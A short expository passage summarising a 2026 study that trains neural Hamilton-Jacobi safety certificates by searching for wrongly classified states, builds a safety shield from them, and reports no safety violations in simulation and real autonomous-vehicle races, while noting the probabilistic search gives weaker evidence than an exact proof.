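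Verification can also improve the shield. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to recognize the states from which a system can stay safe. Their software searches for states that the network wrongly classifies as safe and uses them to improve its training. They then build a shield from the improved network. In simulation and in races with a real autonomous vehicle, the shielded system never broke a safety rule. Because the search is probabilistic, it provides weaker evidence of safety than an exact proof of an invariant.
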